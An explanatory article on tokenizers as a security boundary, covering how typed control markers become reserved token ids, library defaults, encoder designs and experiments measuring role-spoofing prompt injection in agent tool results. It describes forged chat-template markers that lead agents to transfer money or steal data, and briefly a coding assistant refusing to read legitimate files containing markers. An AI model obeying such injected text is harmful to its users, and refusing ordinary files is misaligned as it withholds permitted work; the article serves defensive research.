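# The tokenizer as a security boundary in deployed language models

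## How text becomes tokens, and where trust enters

A tokenizer is the program that converts text into the numbers a language model takes as input. Each number, called a token id, stands for one entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most entries are words or pieces of words, called subwords. A few are reserved control tokens that mark structure, such as the start of a message or the end of a document. The text of a message is not meant to produce control tokens.

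Engineers built tokenizers to represent text efficiently. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) introduced the method that most language models still use, to help translation systems handle words outside their vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. Security became a concern later, when companies deployed language models in chat products and gave them web pages and emails to read. A deployed model now receives its operator's instructions, an unknown user's question and text from a web page as a single list of token ids, with reserved control tokens separating them. This separation depends on the tokenizer not encoding outside text as control tokens.

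### From bytes to token ids

When a customer types a question to an online shop's support assistant, the shop's server receives it as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Software decodes the bytes into Unicode text, a sequence of code points, which are the numbers that the Unicode standard gives to characters. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two to four for characters outside the basic Latin set.

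*Tokenizer*, a reference page from Hugging Face, the company behind the open-source Tokenizers and Transformers libraries, lists four stages of tokenization: a normalizer, a pre-tokenizer, a subword algorithm and a post-processor. It omits the special-token matcher, which matters most for security. The matcher searches the text for the written forms of special tokens and replaces each one with its single id.

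By default, the matcher looks for special tokens in the original input, before any normalization, according to HexDocs' *Tokenizers.AddedToken*, which documents a version of the same library for the Elixir language. The source code in Docs.rs' *fastokens 0.2.0*, an independent tokenizer, divides input the same way. If a stretch of input matches a listed token, the code emits the token's id directly. Otherwise, the stretch goes through the normal pipeline as text. The matcher compares characters and has no information about who typed them.

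The remaining text goes to the normalizer, which may lowercase letters, strip accents or apply Unicode normalization, which gives the same code points to characters that Unicode treats as equivalent. This stage is optional, and the Llama tokenizer skips it. The pre-tokenizer then cuts the text into word-sized chunks, and the subword algorithm never builds a token across a cut. In an example from Hugging Face's *Components*, "Hello my friend, how are you?" becomes eight chunks, two of them punctuation marks.

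The subword algorithm splits each chunk into vocabulary entries and looks up their ids. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) shows that the tokenizer for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, turns "Hello world" into the ids 9906 and 1917, where the entry for 1917 includes the space before "world". The post-processor may then add another id, such as one that marks the beginning of the sequence.

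The language model's first operation is a table lookup. The model holds a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and token id *i* selects row *i*. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. Sennrich and colleagues used 620 numbers per row. Because the input contains only ids, the model can learn spellings only indirectly, from its training data. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, cites work that recovered spellings from pretrained subword models.

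The ids are arbitrary. The id 1917 corresponds to " world" only if the tokenizer's files match the model's weights. These are separate artefacts, and *Between words and characters* points out that practitioners have to check the match themselves. If someone swapped two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary file, the model would look up the wrong embedding rows without raising an error.

### Byte-pair encoding on a small vocabulary

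Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in 1994 as a compression algorithm. Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words. Training starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Each merge adds one vocabulary entry, so the final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

Suppose the training text is the word "abab" repeated ten times. The starting symbols are a and b. The pair a-b occurs 20 times and the pair b-a 10 times, so the first merge creates ab. Each word is now ab followed by ab. This is the only pair left, so the second merge creates abab. Training stops with four entries, a, b, ab and abab, which can have the ids 0, 1, 2 and 3.

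To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them:

| Step | Symbols for "abab" | Token ids |
|---|---|---|
| Split into characters | a, b, a, b | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| First merge: a + b | ab, ab | 2, 2 |
| Second merge: ab + ab | abab | 3 |

The output is the single id 3. For "aba" it would be 2, 0, because the second merge has nothing to join. The one token sequence that the tokenizer's rules produce for a given text is called its canonical tokenization. Other sequences can decode to the same text. For example, the encoder never produces the ids 2, 2 for "abab", but they decode to it, and the model's lookup table accepts them as it does 3.

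Many production tokenizers start from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters, so they can encode any text. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* breaks down the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, into 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text token. The designers added the end-of-text token by hand rather than producing it through a merge, but it has an id like any other token.

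Newer vocabularies hold more such additions, and counts of them differ. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation of Alibaba's open model series, gives 151,643 entries from BPE and 151,646 in total. The difference is three control tokens, which mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. A Qwen tokenizer file that a user posted in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* lists 26 additions and flags 14 of them as special. The markers around tool calls and around the model's reasoning are among the 12 without the flag, though they are plainly structural.

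Two other subword algorithms are common. WordPiece, which Google's BERT uses, scores each candidate merge by dividing the pair's frequency by the product of its parts' frequencies, which favours symbols that occur together more often than chance would predict. In a worked example from Hugging Face, BPE first merges u and g, which occur together 20 times, while WordPiece first merges g and s, which occur together only 5 times but score 0.050 against 0.028. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes an encoder that takes the longest vocabulary entry matching the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder, instead of replaying merges. Unigram, introduced in *Subword Regularization* (2018), starts training with a large set of candidates and discards those that contribute least to the likelihood of the training text. Each remaining entry has a probability,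 and the encoder picks the segmentation whose entries have the highest product of probabilities. Unigram can therefore split a word differently from the other two algorithms even with the same vocabulary. If a, b, ab and abab had probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.05, Unigram would split "abab" into ab and ab (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09) rather than keep it as a single token (0.05). SentencePiece is a software package that offers both BPE and Unigram.

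### The chat template

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Those tokens are its only input, so a conversation has to be written as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

The chat template produces this sequence. A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. The template puts markers around each message, joins the messages in order and usually ends with the marker that opens an assistant turn, so that the most probable continuation is a reply. Hugging Face warns that without that last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

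The shop's sequence opens with its instructions in a system message, followed by the customer's question in a user message. If the model then asks for a parcel's status, the shop's software fetches the courier's tracking page and appends it as a tool result. Qwen formats tool results as "special user messages", which puts the courier's page and the customer's question under the same role. OpenAI's published format for gpt-oss, its open-weight model series, has a separate developer role, and the developer message contains the descriptions of the available tools. The sequence also includes the model's earlier replies. The customer's question and the courier's page are untrusted spans, meaning parts of the prompt that someone other than the deployer wrote.

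The markers get their meaning from fine-tuning. Hugging Face compares two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One encloses user messages in a pair of instruction markers, the other labels each speaker by role, and each would perform drastically worse with the other's markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the convention to about 2020, when GPT-3 users typed speaker names into their prompts, as in a play script, to get an answer instead of a continuation. ChatGPT turned the names into markers that software inserts. Developers later added roles for tools and for reasoning, each to solve an immediate engineering problem. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell as saying that role tags "were a formatting trick that became the security architecture".

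Software can assemble the sequence in two ways, and the choice matters for security. Hugging Face's Transformers library writes the markers as text around the messages, then tokenizes the whole string, using the special-token matcher to convert the markers into ids. Because the markers and the user's words are characters in the same string, only the tokenizer's settings for special tokens can keep them apart. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* instead describes encoding each message separately, then placing the marker ids between the results. Mistral's first tokenizer had encoded its instruction markers as ordinary text, and nothing stopped a user from typing them. The company gives security as one reason for the change and efficiency as another, since a marker that used to take perhaps three tokens now takes one.

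### Who controls each step

An operator who self-hosts a model can change anything in the pipeline. A developer who uses a strings-only API sends messages with role labels, and the provider handles the rest of the pipeline.

| Step | Self-hosted model | API that accepts only strings |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of an untrusted span | Outsider | Outsider |
| Role given to each message | Operator | Developer, from the roles on offer |
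| Chat template | Operator, often with the publisher's default | Provider |
| Normalizer, pre-tokenizer, special-token matcher | Operator, through files and settings | Provider |
| Subword vocabulary | Publisher; the operator can edit the files | Provider |
| Token ids passed to the model | Operator, who can also write them directly | Provider |
| Embeddings | Publisher; the operator can retrain them | Provider |

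OpenAI makes the same distinction for gpt-oss. People who use the model through an API or serving software such as Ollama or vLLM can leave the formatting to that software, while those who write their own inference code must apply the format themselves. Ye and colleagues add that users of hosted services cannot insert role markers, because the provider sanitizes any marker they type, for example by encoding it as several ordinary tokens. API developers cannot see the token ids, so they have to trust the provider to do this.

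Operators who host their own models can inspect the tokenizer, but for years this was hard. Hugging Face acknowledges that before version 5 of its Transformers library, tokenizers were "black boxes", and developers could not easily find out which algorithm a tokenizer used, how it normalized text or where its special tokens were. The library also kept two implementations of each tokenizer, one in Python and one in Rust, and differences between them caused subtle bugs. An operator who never chose a normalizer still runs the one the publisher put in the tokenizer file.

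The shop's customers can submit only strings, whether or not the shop hosts the model itself. An experiment in which the attacker picks token ids directly therefore applies to someone with the operator's access, or to an outsider who gains it through a flaw, but not to a person typing into a chat window.

### Prompt injection and security boundaries

Prompt injection is text in an untrusted span that gets a model to follow instructions its operator or user did not give. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it for interview. The courier's tracking page could hold a similar line for the shop's assistant. The attack is role spoofing when outside text passes for a message from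 a more trusted speaker.

In its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between domains with different levels of trust. Its standard example is the separation between the operating system's kernel and ordinary programs. For a tokenizer, it is more useful to define a security boundary more strictly, as a property of the resulting token sequence that holds for every string an outsider could supply.

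Older systems have separated instructions from data. A parameterised database query passes the user's input separately from the command, and, as David C notes, the database engine then cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how whistling into a telephone handset could once control the network, until a standard adopted in the 1980s moved control signals to a separate channel.

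An attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal, is weaker evidence because even a rate of zero covers only the strings somebody tried. Ye and colleagues report that frontier models of late 2025 scored almost perfectly on standard prompt-injection benchmarks, but skilled people who adapted their attempts succeeded nearly every time.

David C argues that current language models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and may never do so. His argument is about the model, which only predicts next tokens. The tokenizer that runs before it is conventional code, so it can have properties that hold for every input. For example, it can keep every reserved id out of encoded message text. The protection this provides depends on what the model does with the ids it receives.

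### The seven guarantees

People who deploy language models expect seven things at this point in the system, often without distinguishing them, and any one expectation can fail while the others are met.

1. Outside text cannot become a reserved token. For every string in an untrusted span, the only reserved ids in the final sequence are those that the template placed there.
2. The model treats reserved tokens, and only those, as boundaries. A sentence inside a user message keeps a user's authority however its author words it. Training has to produce this behaviour, and no inspection of the tokenizer can confirm it.
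3. One text gives one token sequence. The model only ever receives the canonical tokenization, which for "abab" under the toy BPE vocabulary means 3 and never 2, 2.
4. A filter reads what the model reads. Many deployments put a guard model, a separate classifier, in front of the main model or behind it. The classifier's verdict is worth something only if both work from the same content.
5. A person sees what the model reads. Every character that ends up in a token is visible on a reviewer's screen, and text that looks the same there yields the same ids.
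6. Every token has a learned meaning. The model met each vocabulary entry often enough in training to handle it correctly. An entry that it handles wrongly, often for want of training examples, is a glitch token.
7. The tokenizer's code and files behave as shipped. No input crashes the code, and nobody has altered the vocabulary, the merges or the chat template on the way from the publisher to the server.

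## Can outside text become a reserved control token?

When OpenAI opened its ChatGPT models to developers in March 2023, it also described their chat template, Chat Markup Language (ChatML). Rickard (2023), in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, found the markup more interesting than the API. ChatML shows the model where each piece of text comes from. In a note on the format, preserved in edwardzjl's copy, *openai's chat markup language* (2023), OpenAI wrote that this "gives an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections".

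The tokenizer can act as a security boundary only if outside text cannot produce the control markers. A note in OpenAI's Python repository showed one conversation in two formats, a list that kept every marker apart from the message text and a single string that mixed them. OpenAI called the string "unsafe" because users could type markers into their messages, "similar to SQL injections". It later removed the note. When hanchung.lee asked about the removal on OpenAI's developer forum, the user was told that the company had no current plans to publish the note again.

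In an SQL injection, a program pastes a user's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as code. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described a similar flaw in tokenizer libraries. His *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* showed Hugging Face's Llama 3 tokenizer converting the written form of the end-of-text marker into its reserved id, 128001. If a program tokenized user text this way, a user could end the document by typing the marker. Karpathy guessed that about half of existing code had related bugs. He wanted libraries to remove the conversion "entirely and forever" and programs to add special tokens through separate code.

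The comparison with SQL injection fits because the special-token matcher looks for syntax inside data. A program can apply a similar remedy by passing the markers and the message text to the tokenizer separately, just as a parameterised query keeps SQL code separate from user input.

### What libraries do with a typed marker

Suppose a customer of the online shop types the written form of the end-of-text marker into a question. The tokenizer may convert it to the reserved id, encode it as ordinary subwords, or reject the message. Popular libraries handle this differently.

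By default, OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error when text contains the written form of a special token, because such tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour, according to the comments in *tiktoken/core.py*, its main Python source file. A developer can turn the check off, which encodes GPT-2's end-of-text marker as seven ordinary ids, or list the marker as allowed, which encodes it as the single reserved id 50256. The error message describes both options but puts the one that produces the reserved id first, so a developer rushing to clear the error could easily pick the wrong one.

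By default, Hugging Face's tokenizers convert the text of a control marker into the reserved token. Willison (2024) ran the tokenizer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the marker that opens an assistant turn and got the single id 32001. With the option `split_special_tokens=True`, which Hugging Face added in August 2023, the tokenizer split the same characters into six ordinary ids.

In all of Mistral AI's tokenizers after the first version, control tokens exist only as ids and have no written form. The names in its documentation are for human readers, and if a customer types one, the tokenizer encodes it as ordinary text.

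Qwen's first tokenizer, which uses tiktoken, went through all three behaviours. At first it encoded typed markers as ordinary text. An update by yangapku, *update cpu support, readme and convert_tokens_to_string*, made it raise tiktoken's error instead, with a note to users that the tokenizer "rejects attacks". A later Qwen update, *refactor tokenization and update readme*, made it convert markers to reserved ids by default, with a note to users that injection prevention was now off. Qwen's documentation page, *Tokenization*, still describes ordinary encoding as the correct behaviour. The developers abandoned ordinary encoding because it conflicted with "(albeit unsafe) practice in the community" and gave other programmers an extra step.

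Qwen kept the protection in its own function for assembling chats, which encodes roles and message contents with no special tokens allowed. Developers who used that function were still protected, but those who called the tokenizer directly on outside text now had to know about the setting. Qwen also renamed its spare special tokens so that their written forms would be less likely to appear in normal text by accident, but an attacker can read the new names in the source code.

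| Tokenizer | Result of a typed marker by default | How a developer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| tiktoken | Error | An empty `disallowed_special` gives subwords; `allowed_special` gives the reserved id |
| Hugging Face | Reserved id | `split_special_tokens=True` gives subwords, with exceptions |
| Mistral, after version 1 | Subwords | No written form exists to convert |
| Qwen-7B, after the changes | Reserved id | An empty `allowed_special` gives subwords |

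The community practice behind Qwen's change exists because programs that write the markers as text, as Hugging Face's chat templates do, rely on the tokenizer to convert them into control tokens. A library that suddenly followed Karpathy's advice would break many of these programs.

### An argument that covers every string

Testing covers only the strings that somebody tries. An argument about the tokenizer's construction can cover them all, given three premises:

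1. The software encodes every untrusted span separately and joins the results as token ids, never as text.
2. The tokenizer that encodes those spans has no special-token matcher.
3. The subword algorithm cannot produce a reserved id.

Therefore, no text in an untrusted span yields a reserved id. An id in an encoded span can come from the matcher, the subword algorithm or the post-processor, and the premises rule out the first two as sources of reserved ids. The post-processor may still add one, as in Karpathy's example, where it put the start-of-text id in front of the string. But it adds the same id regardless of the text, and a developer can turn this off with `add_special_tokens=False`.

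For example, we can add a reserved token with the id 4 and the written form "ba" to the toy vocabulary of a, b, ab and abab, which have the ids 0 to 3. With the matcher on, "abab" becomes a, the reserved token and b, or 0, 4, 1. With the matcher removed, "abab" becomes 3, as before, and "ba" becomes 1, 0. No string of a's and b's can then produce 4, because no merge creates it.

The reasoning does not depend on what the text contains, so the guarantee is a security boundary in the strict sense if the premises hold in the deployed system.

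In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) built what they call a source-aware encoder on this plan. On three of four model families, encoding a forged marker as its reserved id raised attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points compared with encoding the same characters as subwords. Their encoder emitted no reserved id from untrusted text in any configuration they served. Their appendices also show several ways a developer can get each premise wrong.

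### Knowing which text came from outside

Software can encode untrusted spans separately only if it still knows where they are. Zhan and colleagues explicitly assume that the deployer knows this. An API request carries part of this information because each message has a role, but a template that writes the whole conversation into one string discards it.

`split_special_tokens` cannot fix this because it applies to the whole string. The developer can either leave it off, which lets the customer's forged marker become a reserved id, or turn it on, which also splits the template's genuine markers into subwords. Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates does not solve the problem when it renders the conversation as one string and tokenizes the result with the matcher on. Karpathy and Willison both thought the function would probably solve it, though Willison wanted to see confirmation.

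Joining the pieces as text causes the same failure later in the pipeline. Safely encoded ids decode to exactly the characters the customer typed, so if another component decodes them and tokenizes the full prompt again, the matcher finds the marker and converts it to a control token. Zhan and colleagues therefore place the defence at the tokenizer call rather than in the string.

A message's role does not reliably show whether its text can be trusted. The shop might paste the courier's tracking page into its system message, and an encoder that treats system messages as trusted would then run the matcher on the courier's text. The model's earlier replies can also contain untrusted text, since they may quote a customer or a web page. Agents add more places where untrusted text must be encoded correctly. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete agent tasks with several tool calls, the median episode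 had six untrusted spans with Qwen3-8B and three with Llama-3.1.

Mistral's design needs less bookkeeping because it treats the text of every message the same way, whoever wrote it. The software never has to decide whether the courier's page is trusted. Operators can't write control tokens into a system message by hand, but few should want to.

Encoding spans separately can change the token ids at their edges, compared with encoding the whole prompt at once, because BPE cannot merge characters across those edges. Zhan and colleagues tested 120 prompts per model and found that separate encoding added at most one token to each prompt on Qwen3-8B and none on Llama-3.1.

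### Removing the matcher and nothing else

Zhan and colleagues describe two natural ways to disable the matcher that fail without any error message.

One option is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, but this setting affects only the added tokens that the tokenizer file flags as special. Other added tokens remain single ids, including Qwen3's markers around tool calls and tool results. A developer who tests the setting on the start-of-turn marker will see it split into subwords and may conclude that outside text can no longer produce control tokens, but the courier's page can still contain a working end-of-tool-result marker.

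Developers can also bypass the matcher by calling the underlying BPE model directly. This keeps out reserved ids if they lie outside the base vocabulary, but it also skips the normalizer and the pre-tokenizer. Leading spaces disappear, some accented letters lose their accents, and an emoji produces an empty list of ids, so the shop's assistant would misread some customers' messages. The developer wouldn't notice these errors when testing with control markers, because those are plain ASCII.

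The correct construction is a copy of the tokenizer with only the matcher's entries removed. Zhan and colleagues checked that this copy's output decodes to exactly the original bytes. A filter that deletes markers would fail this check because a message would produce the same output with or without a marker in it.

### Reserved ids inside the ordinary vocabulary

Most tokenizers add their control tokens after training the subword vocabulary, so the reserved ids lie above the range that merges can produce. This was true of every configuration that Zhan and colleagues served. In Moonshot AI's open model Kimi-K2, however, five tool-protocol ids lie inside the base vocabulary, so removing the matcher does not guarantee that outside text can't produce them.

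In the toy vocabulary, this would be like reserving id 2, the entry for ab, instead of adding a new id. The first merge joins a and b, so anyone who types "ab" would get the reserved id, even without a matcher.

For such tokenizers, Zhan and colleagues use a constrained encoder. It links two positions in the text whenever a vocabulary entry matches the text between them, so each route from the first position to the last is a possible tokenization. The encoder deletes the links that carry reserved ids and takes a shortest remaining route. For "aba", the merges would give ab and a, with ids 2 and 0. If id 2 is forbidden, the only route left is a, b, a, with ids 0, 1 and 0. Some route always exists because a byte-level vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes. On Kimi-K2, the constrained encoder excluded all five ids and reproduced the text exactly.

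This restores the guarantee, but the constrained encoder may also change how the model receives harmless text, because the route with the fewest tokens is not always the split that the merges would have produced. Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of their main encoder on harmless text for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They report no such test for the constrained encoder on Kimi-K2.

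### How much the standard option leaves out

To find out how often `split_special_tokens` misses something important, Zhan and colleagues took the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on the Hugging Face Hub that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loads without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer configuration, so the sample had 67 distinct configurations.

For each model, they encoded the written form of every added token with and without the option. If the result was the same single id both times, the option had no effect on that token. They then sorted these tokens by function, because model families spell the same marker differently. Finally, to check that an attacker could reach each token, they placed its written form inside a message and looked for its id in the finished prompt. They regard their count as a lower bound because it leaves out tokens that the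 template emits anyway, and an extra copy of one of those could also do harm.

In 33 of the 67 configurations, the option left at least one reachable tool-protocol token untouched. These configurations cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. The number of such tokens ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. Four models also had a role marker that the option missed.

The results for the families in the study and their close relatives show how much depends on the publisher:

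| Model | Added tokens the option leaves as single ids | Of these, tool-protocol tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |

The tool-protocol class also includes the markers around a model's reasoning, so a configuration could be among the 33 without exposing any marker for tool calls or tool results. For Qwen3, two of the six tokens are reasoning markers and the other four surround tool calls and tool results.

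The census also covers published files rather than running systems. One operator may encode messages separately and have no problem, while another may never have turned the option on, in which case the flagged tokens get through as well. The 64% figure is therefore the share of popular models that the standard fix doesn't fully cover, and it is weak evidence of how many deployments are open to attack.

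Such a gap is most dangerous in tool results, which carry text from web pages, emails and files written by people the operator doesn't know. The model relies on the markers around that text to identify where it ends.

### Serving software and the model's own output

Many operators leave tokenization to serving software such as vLLM. Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM 0.11.0 by typing each of six chat and tool markers into a user message and a tool result. In every case, vLLM passed the typed marker to the model as its reserved token ID.

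Their check covers a single release. An operator who runs a newer one can repeat it by sending a message that contains a marker and inspecting the prompt's token ids. Karpathy likewise advises anyone who writes code around a tokenizer to look at the tokens. Because vLLM accepts prompts as token ids, an operator can also avoid the question by encoding the untrusted spans separately before sending the prompt. Zhan and colleagues supplied their prompts as token ids in their experiments.

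Even if the encoder never turns outside text into a reserved id, the model can still generate one. Each id a language model generates goes straight into the sequence without passing through the tokenizer. In July 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked GPT-4 for help with code involving the GPT-2 tokenizer, and the reply suddenly turned to obesity. Carlini (2023) explains in *Little Bobby* that GPT-4 ignored the end-of-text marker when it came from the user, but could be led to generate the reserved token itself and then continue as though a new, unrelated document had begun.

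Carlini guessed that the serving code stopped at the token that ends a chat message but not at the older token that ends a document, which the model could still emit because of its original training. OpenAI told him it was not worried about anyone exploiting the bug, and Carlini called it "not really an exploit". The model is long out of date, but generation still works the same way. An operator has to decide in the serving code what happens when the model emits each reserved id, and cannot forbid them all, because the model must emit some of them to end its turn or call a tool.

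### The cost of refusing text

Some legitimate text contains control-token markers. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the code search and coding tools company Sourcegraph, krzysztop described a repository for learning about language models. Sourcegraph's assistant refused to read files in it that mentioned a model's special tokens. The reply was that this was an intended guardrail against prompt injection. A later message suggested some form of escaping, as web pages do with HTML.

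Refusing text that contains a marker keeps reserved ids out, but it also lets outsiders make requests fail. If the courier's tracking page contained a marker, the shop's assistant would raise an error each time it tried to read the page. An assistant for programmers will also encounter these strings regularly in chat templates, tokenizer files and documentation like Qwen's.

Encoding the marker as subwords gives the same guarantee and lets the text through. This is in effect the escaping requested in the forum message, without changing the file. In Qwen's own example, a line of code that prints the end-of-text marker becomes eight ordinary ids instead of four ids, one of them reserved. The model can then process the line as code, without a document boundary in the middle.

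Zhan and colleagues also tested whether their encoder harms normal use. They ran it on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on agents, with the attacks removed. It changed no tokens for any of the three models they tried. They also had agents carry out 57 AgentDojo tasks, three times each, without any attack. The agents completed 69.0% of the tasks with the defence and 64.9% without it, a difference within the noise. This test could only have detected a change of about 14 points or more, so on its own it is weak evidence. The token comparison is much stronger evidence, because identical token ids mean that the model receives the same input with or without the defence.

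Neither test included text that quotes markers, which is where the ids do change. A coding assistant that edits chat templates would be a natural place to look for drawbacks. Karpathy noticed in 2024 that ChatGPT could not repeat the end-of-text marker, and suspected that the system was deleting it. For someone fixing a template, an assistant that silently drops the markers may be worse than one that refuses.

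### A proposed entry in the weakness catalogue

A December 2025 proposal would add this problem to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Security tools and vulnerability reports use its entry numbers to identify the type of mistake behind a flaw. The proposal, *Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams* (stevechristeycoley, 2025), describes systems that let user-controlled input become role markers, tool-call markers or other control tokens. According to the proposal, developers may assume this is impossible because they think of the tokens as internal to the model.

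One of the proposal's two examples uses tool-call markers, which Hugging Face's option often misses. Under the proposal, developers would filter, escape or validate input "at every inference layer", but one correctly built encoder at the last step before the model is enough.

A separate CWE entry for typed markers that become reserved ids would let a vendor report the bug, and a customer verify the repair, without either having to claim anything about prompt injection as a whole. The bug is in conventional code and has a known fix. It is arguably covered already by CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, whose description mentions "special characters or tags" among the ways to override a system prompt. But that entry covers any prompt that leaves a model unable to tell user input from developer instructions, which nobody knows how to prevent completely. CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML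 Products* acknowledges a related difficulty, that it is still hard to distinguish attacks on AI systems from the weaknesses underneath.

CWE reviews outside proposals in 18 phases. In April 2026 this one was in phase 3, in which an analyst reviews the initial submission. Version 4.20 of the catalogue, released that month, listed four weaknesses specific to AI, none of them about special tokens. Version 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026 with 16 new weaknesses, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). That version is the first place for a vendor to look for an entry to cite for this bug.

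## How much authority a reserved token carries in the model

A correct encoder never produces reserved ids from outside text, but training determines what the model does with the ids it receives. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that reserved tokens are the only valid sign of a new message, and that even a two-layer network could in principle find the current role by looking up the token after the start marker. But a model may learn a different method that works just as well on its training data.

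A forged marker gives the model two cues, its reserved id and its text. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) reports that wrapping injected instructions in the model's own chat template raised average attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 5.18% to 32.05%. The template supplied both cues, so this figure doesn't separate their effects. If the text caused most of the increase, keeping reserved ids out of the courier's tracking page would do little to protect the shop.

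### One text, two encodings

Zhan and colleagues separated the cues by changing the token ids while keeping the text the same. A forged start-of-turn marker in the courier's page can reach Qwen3-8B as one reserved id or as six subwords. Both versions decode to the same bytes and look identical in every log. Only the operator, not the courier, can choose between them, so the comparison measures what the operator gains by encoding outside text safely.

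In each test case, a tool result contained a forged system message with the attacker's instruction. The experiment compared four versions of it:

| Condition | Forged markers | Other text in the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved ids | Encoded normally |
| Split | Subwords | Encoded normally |
| Matched | Reserved ids | Some words cut into extra tokens |
| Plain text | None; role names written as ordinary words | Encoded normally |

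Splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, depending on the model, and the extra length alone might disturb the model. The matched condition controls for this by adding the same number of tokens in each case while leaving the markers intact. The extra tokens come from cutting ordinary words into smaller pieces than the tokenizer would produce, much as "abab" can be encoded as 2, 2 instead of 3 in the toy vocabulary. The split and matched prompts therefore have the same bytes and the same number of tokens, and the main remaining difference is whether the markers keep their reserved ids. If the odd cuts weaken the attack in the matched condition, the measured effect will be smaller.

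Zhan and colleagues call this effect the identity gap:

identity gap = attack success rate (matched) − attack success rate (split)

On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks using instructions that do direct harm succeeded 97.8% of the time with the reserved ids (about 391 of 400 cases) and 39.7% without them (about 159 of 400), a gap of about 58 points. With the reserved ids but no extra tokens, the rate was 98.2%, so the added length barely lowered the success rate.

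Every condition used the same 400 cases, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate samples. Each model always picked its most probable next token, but outcomes still varied because the serving software grouped requests differently from run to run, which changed the arithmetic slightly. Between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes flipped between identical runs, depending on the model and the attack. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant every time.

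### What the benchmarks count as success

The main experiment used test cases from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team whose first author is also named Zhan. *InjecAgent* combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty instructions call for direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door, and 32 call for stealing data. The benchmark gives the agent one simulated tool result containing the instruction, then checks the agent's next action.

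In the original benchmark, a data theft succeeds only if the agent fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker. The fixed-bytes experiment counted a success as soon as the attacker's tool appeared in the model's next output. Its data-theft rates therefore measure only the first step, and some of those thefts might have failed at the second.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more demanding test, with four simulated environments for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. The agent has to choose its own tools over several steps, and ordinary code then checks the state of the environment, for example whether the money has left the account. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

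### Results on four model families

On InjecAgent, the reserved ids accounted for most of the attack in three of the four families. The rates are percentages and the gaps are percentage points:

| Model | Attack type | Matched | Split | Plain text | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
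| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged template without its reserved ids did worse than an injection with no template, so an attacker facing a correct encoder would have done better to leave the markers out.

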